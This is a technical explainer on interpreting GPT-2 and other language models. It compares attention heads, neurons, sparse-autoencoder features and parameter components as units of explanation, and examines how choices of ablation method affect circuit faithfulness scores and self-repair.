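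An attention head may seem to make no sense for at least two reasons. It may do several jobs, or it may do part of a job that can only be understood by looking at several heads together. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* argues that these cases are hard to tell apart in real language models because nobody knows the true features and computations in advance.

### The best case for heads

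Some researchers still defend heads as units. *HydraHead* (2026) argues that the IOI circuit shows that heads are fine-grained enough to capture complex multistep computations. It also cites earlier work in which researchers removed most of a model's heads with little loss of quality. Heads may well be the right level for deciding which heads to remove or modify, but we can know that a head is needed without knowing what it computes.

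The copy-suppression study is stronger evidence for heads, because McDougall and colleagues tried to explain what a single head does on all text. They chose head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, which had seemed odd because it lowers the score of the correct name. The researchers found that this is one case of a more general behavior, which they call copy suppression. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

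In a sample from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit, 80% were copy suppression. The weights support the same description. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For about 96%, when the model is predicting the token, the head attends to that token more strongly than to any other.

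McDougall and colleagues then designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression:

1. Split the head's output into the contributions it brings from each earlier token.
2. Keep the contributions from the 5% of these tokens that the model currently predicts most strongly, and replace the others with their averages.
3. From each contribution that remains, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

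They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. The baseline was a mean ablation of the head's entire direct effect on the output:

effect explained = 1 − (KL with copy suppression kept / KL with the head ablated)

The result was 76.9%, averaged over OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. On the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most, it was 88.1%. This is impressive for a one-sentence description. The description also explains some of the backup behaviour in the IOI circuit. When the name movers are ablated, they no longer predict "Mary", so the two negative heads have less to suppress. These two heads account for 39% of the compensation.

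Part of the 76.9% may not be specific to copy suppression, because many other late heads scored above 50% when McDougall and colleagues applied the filters in steps 2 and 3 separately. Head 10.7 still scored higher than any other head on the full test. The result also depends on the metric. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases in loss can't cancel out. They often cancel because the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better.

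A larger problem is that the ablation uses the model's own attention weights, so it doesn't test whether the explanation can predict how strongly the head attends to each token. When McDougall and colleagues calculated the attention only from how strongly the model was predicting each token, they recovered 25% of the effect. They raised this to 61% by including related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and by fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. They didn't identify everything in the head's input that affects its attention, and they say they can't explain precisely when or how much copy suppression occurs.

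So the explanation is incomplete even for a head that is unusually easy to interpret, and even for just the part of its effect that reaches the output directly. To reach even this partial explanation, McDougall and colleagues had to divide the head's output by source token and by direction, which are much smaller units than the head itself.

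## If not heads, what should the units of explanation be?

McDougall and colleagues chose their smaller units by hand to test one hypothesis about one head. A full explanation of GPT-2 needs units that researchers can find throughout the model before they know what any of them does. The three main candidates are the model's own neurons and channels, features that a second network learns from the model's activations, and components of the model's weights. Researchers can also train a new model with mostly zero weights, so that its neurons and channels are easier to interpret, but this doesn't by itself explain GPT-2.

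### Neurons and channels

An MLP block in GPT-2 can be divided into neurons without approximation, because its output is a weighted sum of its 3,072 neurons' activations plus a constant. The usual objection to using neurons as units is that most of them are polysemantic. If the model also spreads each property over many neurons, a circuit made of neurons might have to be enormous.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how large such circuits need to be. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 459,000 neurons, and four tasks on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each task, they did the following:

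1. They took 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and estimated how much each neuron contributes to the logit difference between the two verb forms.
2. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.
3. On 40 new pairs, they set every other neuron to its mean activation and measured the logit difference again.

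faithfulness = (D(circuit) − D(none)) / (D(model) − D(none))

D is the average logit difference, and D(none) is its value when all the neurons are set to their means. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, which should reduce the score to zero. About 200 neurons came close to the ideal result on both tests. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many nodes.

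This result depended on two choices. One was that Arora and colleagues used the MLP's neurons themselves, whereas earlier comparisons had used the channels of the MLP's output. Using neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because no nonlinearity acts on the output channels one at a time, which is also true of the channels of a head. This is fairly strong evidence against using channels as units.

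The other choice was how to estimate a neuron's contribution. Ablating every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A common method, integrated gradients, moves the activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other and averages the gradient along the way. Neuron circuits found this way were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to a method called RelP, which freezes the attention weights and most of the other nonlinear steps before calculating the gradient. They used the frozen model only to choose neurons and calculated the final scores on the real model, so RelP didn't make the test easier.

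The test was still lenient. It used mean ablation, simple sentences and a choice between two verb forms. The attention blocks also ran as usual, so the 200 neurons don't explain how the model finds the subject.

A small circuit also doesn't show that each of its neurons has a single meaning. In a version of Llama given simple addition problems, one neuron's contribution almost perfectly identifies sums ending in 7. Its automatic description, based on the ordinary text that activates it, is about years such as 2017 or 1797 in discussions of US presidents. Another neuron contributes when the tens digit of the sum is 6, and its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president for much of the 1960s. Hardly anyone would have predicted the arithmetic from these descriptions, though the connection is easy to see afterwards. Other neurons have different roles depending on the sign of their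 activation. One is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

Neuron circuits are also hard to read. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found 257 important neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. One of these had a clear role, since rescaling it changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every task. This is reasonable in a case study, but a full explanation would have to include those neurons. On the grammar tasks, the circuits needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

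It is also unclear how much of this applies to GPT-2. In Llama's MLPs, but not GPT-2's, a second learned value multiplies each neuron's activation, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this may help keep the neurons sparse. They found similar results in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have the same kind of MLP as Llama.

### Learned features

If the important directions don't line up with neurons or channels, a researcher can try to learn them. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder uses f to build an approximation x̂ of the original:

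f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. In GPT-2 small, x might be the 768 numbers of the residual stream and f might have 24,576 entries. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. In the earlier example of three colours stored in two channels, a good autoencoder would learn one feature for each colour.

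Training minimises this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any one token, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Some versions drop the second term and instead keep only the k largest feature activations.

The two terms conflict even when an activation consists of a single feature. If that feature has strength 5 and the autoencoder gives it strength f, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the autoencoder gives the feature strength 4.5, so the approximation is off by 0.5 even though the direction is exactly right. Versions that keep only the k largest activations avoid this problem, but they lose whatever the other features would have contributed.

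An autoencoder describes a state of the model at one point and not how the model computed it. A researcher could train one before an MLP and another after it, but the path between the two sets of features would still run through all 3,072 neurons. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It has the same encoder and decoder, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

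loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Each feature of a transcoder therefore reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another. Suppose feature i writes direction w(i), and feature j in a later layer reads direction r(j). If the normalisation is held fixed, the direct effect of i on the input of j at the same position is f(i) × (w(i) · r(j)). The dot product is the same on all text, as a general description of the connection requires.

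A cross-layer transcoder goes further. A feature in layer k reads the stream there but can write to the MLP output of layer k and of every later layer, so the predicted MLP output of layer m is

ŷ(m) = Σ D(k→m) f(k), summed over all k ≤ m

If the model strengthens the same property in several layers, one feature of a cross-layer transcoder can account for all of it, whereas ordinary transcoders would need a near-copy in each layer. But a cross-layer transcoder can also do in one step what the model does in several, and so give the right output through a different computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues more generally that such replacement networks are wider than the original and use different functions, so they can learn computations that the original architecture couldn't perform.

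### Reconstruction error and feature splitting

An autoencoder's approximation is never perfect, so x = x̂ + e, where e is the reconstruction error. The explanation is incomplete whether researchers include e or leave it out. If they add e back in when they run the model, as an extra node called an error node, the output exactly matches the original model's, but e is a vector of 768 unexplained numbers that differs for every token. If they leave e out, every number in the explanation comes from a feature, but the model predicts text less well.

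Error nodes can also make a feature circuit look smaller than it is. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, an autoencoder's error could count as a single node in the circuit if its score was high enough.

Leaving out the error can greatly increase the model's loss. Gao and others at OpenAI replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, this raised the loss to what GPT-4 had after only 10% of its pretraining compute. The loss can rise a lot even when the squared error is small, because the squared error weights all directions equally, and a small component of the activation might determine a rare prediction.

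Feature splitting would remain a problem even if the error were zero. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas in lists, commas in dates and full stops. Each token then needs fewer or better-fitting features, so the loss falls. In the extreme case, the dictionary would be a lookup table with one feature for every text in the training set, and it wouldn't explain how the model handles a new text.

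Splitting matters for completeness because the list of features has no natural end. Someone who had described all 24,576 features in one dictionary could train a larger dictionary and get a different list, with no obvious reason to prefer either.

A related problem, absorption, makes feature descriptions unreliable. Suppose one feature is active on words that start with "s" and another on the word "short". Because "short" always starts with "s", the autoencoder can reduce the activity penalty by including the "starts with s" direction in the "short" feature and leaving the first feature inactive on that word. The description "words that start with s" then has an exception that comes from the penalty rather than from how GPT-2 works.

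### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. The version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

W = Σ u(c) v(c)ᵀ + Δ

When the model multiplies W by an activation x, subcomponent c computes the dot product v(c) · x and outputs u(c) scaled by the result. Each subcomponent therefore reads one direction and writes one direction, like a transcoder feature, but it is a piece of the model's own weights. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ is the difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents. Including it makes the sum equal W by definition, and training keeps it small.

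There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, and most of them are useless. The method looks for a split in which the model needs only a few subcomponents on any given text and can do without the rest in any combination. A second network estimates how much the model needs each subcomponent at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. This number is its causal importance, g(c). The test then multiplies each subcomponent by a number m(c) between g(c) and 1:

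W′ = Σ m(c) u(c) v(c)ᵀ + m(Δ) Δ

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay, while one with an importance of 0 can be fully present, fully absent or anything in between, and so can Δ. The output should be nearly the same in every case. There are too many cases to try them all, so training uses random values of m along with values chosen by an adversary, a gradient-based search for the values that change the output most. Training also penalises high importance values, subcomponents that the model needs on many tokens, and a large Δ.

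Removing all the unneeded parts together would be a much weaker test. Suppose subcomponent A adds 5 to the logit of "Mary" and subcomponent B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the weaker test would let someone call both irrelevant. The stronger test also removes each one alone, which changes the logit by 5 and shows that both matter.

The stronger test also rules out the lookup table, in which each training text has its own component that reproduces the model's output on that text by itself. The lookup table would do perfectly if the test removed all the other components each time, but it would fail if some of them were left on. For the same reason, if one set of components is enough to explain one text and another set is enough to explain a second, the two sets together should work for both.

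### A decomposition of a four-layer model

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their collaborators applied this method to a language model they trained themselves. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Of these, 28 million are outside the embeddings, compared with 85 million in GPT-2 small. The researchers split the model's 24 weight matrices, but not its embeddings, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of them ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of these at each token.

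The table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts of the decomposition in place, always without the remainder Δ.

| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
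| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Whether this is a good result depends heavily on the metric. With a loss of 2.94, the decomposition recovers 97% of the loss relative to a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which has a loss of 10.8, but only 12% of the compute. Most of the fall in loss comes early in training, so the last few percent of that fall reflects much of what the model learned. The 12% compares fairly well with the 10% for GPT-4, since Goodfire replaced nearly the whole model rather than just one layer, but the two models are so different that the comparison is only rough.

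The results under adversarial ablation were much worse. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. The adversary could remove subcomponents only as far as their importance values allowed, so many combinations of removals that should have been harmless were very harmful.

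*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that perfect robustness isn't the right goal. Superposition produces small amounts of interference in circuits that the model isn't using, and a strong enough adversary could add these up until they changed the output. Requiring perfect robustness could therefore rule out a decomposition most people would consider correct. But nobody knows how much robustness is enough, and Goodfire's researchers expect that much more is possible than they achieved.

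In one of their case studies, the model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "The princess lost". When the researchers searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction alone, they found six. Some of these carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the others respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. With only these six active, the model gave "her" a probability of 90%. But the probability fell below 0.05% when an adversary could restore any amount of the other subcomponents, which the search had left out.

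Six subcomponents were enough to produce "her" but not to suppress the other words that the rest of the model would have favoured. When the researchers required the explanation to withstand an adversary during the search, they needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" under attack was 44%. They describe the main pathways among the 150 but don't claim to understand the whole set. Ninety-five of the 150 also appeared at the same positions in the explanation of "his" in "The prince lost his crown", so the model seems to reuse many parts.

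When Goodfire replaced all four MLPs at once, its subcomponents raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder with a similar number of active units. But Goodfire had trained the subcomponents to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When both were trained with the same objective, this lead disappeared, although the transcoders did worse when tested on a different objective from the one they were trained on.

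Parameter decomposition had a clear advantage on feature splitting. Goodfire trained versions with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents, and the number in use barely changed. The transcoders used more features when they had a larger dictionary, and a further check suggested that the extra features were splits of old ones rather than new discoveries.

### Comparing neurons, features and parameter components

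| | Neurons | Learned features | Parameter components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Exact | Leave an error | Exact in total, but not when only the needed ones stay |
| Simplicity | No extra parts, but many act together | Few active at once, from a very large dictionary | Few needed at once, from a dictionary about as large as the weights |
| Attention | Not covered | Needs other methods for attention weights | Same method as for MLPs |
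| One meaning on all text | Usually not | More often, with splits and exceptions | More often, but some have several |

The exactness of neurons is a limited advantage, because a full explanation also has to describe each unit, and "active on years such as 2017" is inexact whether it describes a neuron, a feature or a subcomponent. With exact units, any remaining error must come from the descriptions or from omitted parts, whereas learned features introduce some error themselves, which better descriptions can't remove.

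None of the three makes the model as a whole much shorter to write down. An autoencoder with 24,576 features for GPT-2's residual stream has about 38 million weights. A cross-layer transcoder with that many features in each of the twelve layers would have about 1.7 billion, nearly 14 times as many as GPT-2. Goodfire's 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, and the matrices they replace contain 28 million. The units do shorten explanations of what the model does on individual texts, because only a small fraction of them matter for each text. An account of the whole model would also need a short way to organise the units. Goodfire's researchers have a method for grouping subcomponents, but they haven't tuned it carefully. They rarely used it because they could usually interpret subcomponents without it.

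Attention is the best argument for parameter components. Kissane and colleagues' autoencoders describe the information that heads move, but they don't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. Parameter decomposition splits the query and key matrices too, so within each head the attention score between two tokens becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents. If x is the activation at the query token and y the one at the key token, each pair contributes

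(v(q) · x) (u(q) · u(k)) (v(k) · y)

leaving aside scaling and the effect of position. In one pair, the query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and the key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it", mostly in one head and a little in another. The mechanism isn't very tidy, since it often picks out an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and a different key subcomponent does part of the same job. Still, this is a description of why the model attends to a particular word, and neither neurons nor transcoder features provide one.

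Goodfire's account of how subcomponents affect each other is less complete. It uses gradients to estimate the strength of each connection on one text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that nobody could calculate the model's output from the resulting graphs alone, because they leave out what the nonlinearities do when several subcomponents act together. So the paper offers good candidates for units, but it doesn't yet give the rules for how they interact.

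The evidence that any of these units keeps one meaning on all text is weak. Goodfire gave a language model several texts, all but one of which activated the same unit, and asked it to find the odd one out. Subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. But one subcomponent in the princess example is active on both female names and various scientific contexts, and some subcomponents seemed to contribute to two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of their input.

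The researchers also edited a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". Changing the direction it writes made the model much more likely to complete any emoticon as a surprised face, which supports their description of the subcomponent. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with less disruption elsewhere. The researchers had also chosen emoticons because the relevant subcomponents looked unusually specialised. Both the edit and the odd-one-out test rely on samples of text, so they could easily miss a rare second meaning.

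## Why are zero and mean ablation considered too weak?

Researchers use ablation in two ways. They remove one node from a model to see whether that node matters, or they keep a circuit and remove everything else to see whether the circuit is enough on its own. *Causal Scrubbing*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mentions an example of each. Researchers at Anthropic removed induction heads from language models, which made the models worse at learning from earlier parts of a text. Wang and colleagues kept the Mary-and-John circuit and mean-ablated everything else.

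Zero and mean ablation can mislead in two ways. If the replacement value does damage of its own, it makes an irrelevant node look important and a good circuit look bad. An important node looks irrelevant, and an incomplete circuit looks complete, if the replacement leaves some of the information in place or the rest of the model compensates. The second error is more serious for anyone who wants a full explanation, because it makes the work look finished.

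### Four ways to replace a node

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the common ablation methods in one notation. A(x) is a node's normal value on input x, and M(x, a) is the model's output on x when the node's value is set to a.

| Method | Ablated output |
|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) |
| Mean | M(x, E[A(X′)]) |
| Resample | M(x, A(X′)) |
| Optimal | M(x, a\*) |

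X′ is an input drawn at random from the reference distribution, independently of x, and E is the average over such inputs. The optimal value a\* is the constant that does the least damage on average:

a\* = the a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

L measures how far the ablated output is from the original. There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. With all four methods, the replacement contains no information about the input x.

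### The most damaging test isn't always the strongest

Suppose a model outputs a + b, where b has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and someone claims that b doesn't matter. The three standard methods give these average squared errors:

- Zero ablation removes b entirely, so the error is b itself and its average square is 3² + 1 = 10.
- Mean ablation replaces b with 3, so the error is b − 3 and its average square is the variance, 1.
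- Resample ablation replaces b with an independent draw b′. The error is b − b′, and since the variances add, its average square is 2.

All three methods show that b matters. Zero ablation does by far the most damage, but 9 of its 10 units of damage come from removing a value that is the same for every input.

Now suppose that z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the model outputs its absolute value. The output is then 1 whichever input z comes from. But zero and mean ablation both set z to 0, a value it never normally takes, so the model outputs 0 and the squared error is 1. Resampling sets z to +1 or −1, so the output is still 1 and the error is zero.

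Replacing an activation with a constant can also make a false claim look true. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model with a backup module that takes over when another module is switched off. In a simplified version, nodes p and q both carry the same sign, +1 or −1. The model outputs p, unless p is exactly 0, in which case it outputs q. Suppose someone claims that p plays no part. Zero and mean ablation both set p to 0, so the model outputs q, which is still correct. Under resampling, p has the wrong sign half the time. Each wrong sign gives a squared error of 4, so the average error is 2 and the claim fails.

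| Claim | True? | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b doesn't matter to a + b | No | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It doesn't matter which input z comes from | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p plays no part when q is available | No | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A strong test rejects false explanations, but it must also be able to accept true ones, or a rejection would mean little. Neither property depends on how much damage the method does in general. Zero ablation does the most damage to a + b, yet it rejects the true claim about z and accepts the false one about p. Resampling gets all three right, although Redwood's researchers call their backup example somewhat unrealistic.

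### Missing information and misleading information

Resampling has its own weakness, which Li and Janson call spoofing. It can insert information that is wrong for the current input or that conflicts with what the rest of the model has computed. They distinguish this from deletion, the loss of information that the model needed.

They give the example of a classifier that relies on one node to tell its two possible inputs apart. Without the node's information, the model should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the node's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures the effect of removing the information.

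Of all constant replacements, optimal ablation causes the least spoofing. Li and Janson compared ablation methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured by the usual methods comes from the choice of replacement rather than from the missing information.

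They also ranked the nodes by importance and compared the rankings with those from matched prompts, where the replacement activation comes from the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

This is a good argument for using optimal ablation to measure whether a single node matters, but a much weaker one for using it to confirm that a circuit is sufficient. When Li and Janson searched for circuits with 1,000 connections, the best one under optimal ablation deviated from the full model 62% less than the best one under mean ablation, and 88% less than the best one under resampling. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than people had thought. But the search picks the constants that make the circuit look as good as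 possible, so it could also make a wrong circuit look right. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use, as it would with the backup node q, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

### Zero is not a neutral value

Zero ablation sets a node's activation to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the model. If a head's output always includes a large constant, later layers have adapted to that constant during training, and removing it can disrupt them even if the head has nothing to do with the task. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that a zero can itself act as a strong signal to later nodes if it is an unusual value for the ablated node.

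The problem grows with the number of nodes or connections removed, so it is worst in tests of whether a small circuit is enough to do the task on its own. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) zeroed between 71% and 95% of the connections in several language models. In the models with at least 410 million parameters, accuracy fell to 0.5% or less. When whole nodes were zeroed instead, those models had 35% to 90% accuracy. With means instead of zeros, the circuits kept 14% to 68% accuracy on the inputs used to find them. A score near zero after zeroing connections therefore doesn't show that the circuits were wrong.

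Zero ablation can also make circuits larger than they need to be. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining good performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Some of the extra components may do nothing for the task except supply a constant that later layers depend on.

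A mean is usually closer to the model's normal activations, but it can still be an unusual value. If a head's outputs lie roughly on a ring, their mean is in the empty middle. Resampling at least inserts a value that the node takes on some input, but the combination of that value with the rest of the model's activations probably never occurs. Li and Janson argue that this is true of almost any intervention inside a network, because the value of one neuron can usually be worked out from the others in its layer. An ablation should therefore be judged by whether later computation responds to the unusual part of the state it creates, not just by whether that state is unusual.

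### What a mean can leave in place

Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference distribution and keeps whatever is constant. In the example of a + b, it removes the variation in b but keeps the 3, which may be the information the model uses.

This happened in an early version of Wang and colleagues' work. They replaced the activations outside their circuit with averages over Mary-and-John prompts built from the same template. Ablating the duplicate token and induction heads this way had little effect, which suggested that these heads hardly mattered.

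But every one of those prompts contains a repeated name. Averaging over many names hides which name occurred twice, but later heads could still use the fact that one did. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to averages over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages no longer indicate that a name was repeated, so the role of the duplicate token and induction heads became visible.

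Resampling wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because an activation from another Mary-and-John prompt also contains the information that a name has been repeated. The error came from the reference distribution, which researchers have to choose for mean, resample and optimal ablation.

| Reference distribution | What the replacement still contains | What the circuit can therefore leave out |
|---|---|---|
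| Mary-and-John prompts | A name has been repeated, and a name comes next | How the model detects repetition, and how it knows to give a name |
| The same templates with three different names | A name comes next | How the model knows to give a name |
| All pretraining text | Only what is common to most text | Little that is specific to the task |

Researchers have computed the means over both narrow and broad distributions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses altered prompts for the task in question, while *Circuit Breaking* uses the whole training set. A narrow distribution isolates a precise question. For a task on Python code, for example, averaging over other Python prompts lets the circuit leave out the parts that recognise the language. A full explanation of the model would have to include those parts, so a broad distribution suits that purpose better.

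However, broad distributions make spoofing more likely. If a researcher inserts an activation from a legal contract into a sentence about Mary and John, the model may fail because the two conflict, even if the node normally contributes nothing. Matched prompts avoid much of this because they change only a few words. But someone has to design them by hand for each task, and Li and Janson doubt that this is always possible for more general behaviours. They also note that a matched prompt can reveal information about the original, since the two share most of their words.

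### How much the faithfulness score depends on the test

Wang and colleagues' 87% comes from one combination of choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and varied the test. They list six choices: the size of the nodes, whether to ablate nodes or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. No two of the seven earlier papers they compared used the same combination.

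| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of nodes | Higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the means | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Higher |

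Ablating connections should be the fairest test of this circuit, because Wang and colleagues specified it in terms of connections between heads at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it that way, the median score was well over 100%. A score over 100% is no better than 100%, because it means the circuit prefers "Mary" more strongly than GPT-2 does. The ablation probably removed something that normally weakens this preference.

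The damage from mean ablation falls as the number of prompts grows, at least in part because a mean over a few prompts acts somewhat like a resample ablation. In the example of a + b, suppose the researcher replaces b with the average of n random draws. The expected squared error is then 1 + 1/n. With one draw it is 2, the same as for resampling. With seven, roughly the number per template that Wang and colleagues used, it is 1.14, and with 100 it is 1.01.

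The order of averaging can matter even more. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. If we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The percentage for a single prompt can be enormous when the model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

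Extreme outliers come partly from dividing by small numbers, but scores also varied widely between ordinary prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. So the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, which is a serious problem if it is meant to explain how the model works on each one. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

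Their companion post, also called *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, describes a more extreme change. Another group had found a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, that identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays, and had tested it with mean ablation. When Miller and colleagues resampled instead, accuracy fell to zero. Random guessing would get about a third right, so the resampled activations probably pushed the model towards another athlete's sport. The original group wasn't trying to find the whole circuit, so this result counts less against the part they found than it otherwise would.

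Two ablation tests can disagree about whether a circuit needs a connection because they remove different information. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiled program rather than from training, so the correct algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the position of each token. Positions are the same on every input, so resampling preserves this information and the circuit can leave the connection out, but zero ablation removes the information, so the circuit has to include it.

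Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model, and all three seemed to make mistakes. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the list of correct connections assumed zero ablation. Miller and colleagues corrected the list and made all the methods work on connections, after which all three found the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation, and scores from different papers are usually not comparable.

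The choice of ablation can also affect conclusions about how a model is organised. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits performed slightly better on the input range they came from than circuits from other ranges did. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. The paper attributes it to the resampled activations rather than real specialisation. But mean and zero ablation may have been too crude to detect a small effect, especially since zero ablation left the larger models with almost no accuracy.

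### Self-repair

Even a well-chosen replacement can hide a node's importance if later parts of the model compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. This is why the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers. McDougall and colleagues found that some backup heads attend less to "Mary" when the name movers are already predicting it. Without the name movers, these heads attend to "Mary" more and raise its logit themselves.

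Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this isn't limited to one type of sentence. They resample-ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary pretraining text. For each head, they compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct contribution

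If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had substantial self-repair on average. Self-repair varied so much between tokens that, for some heads, there was no clear relation between the head's contribution and the drop in the logit. On some tokens, the model did better without a head that had directly raised the correct logit.

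Some self-repair occurs without any other head or neuron reacting. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and all the remaining contributions grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

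Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the head's lost contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they consider the figure only a rough indication. The effect occurs with every common type of ablation. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, resample ablation shortened the residual stream 91% of the time, mean ablation 99% and zero ablation 100%. Zero ablation can change the stream's length so much that removing a helpful head raises the correct token's logit.

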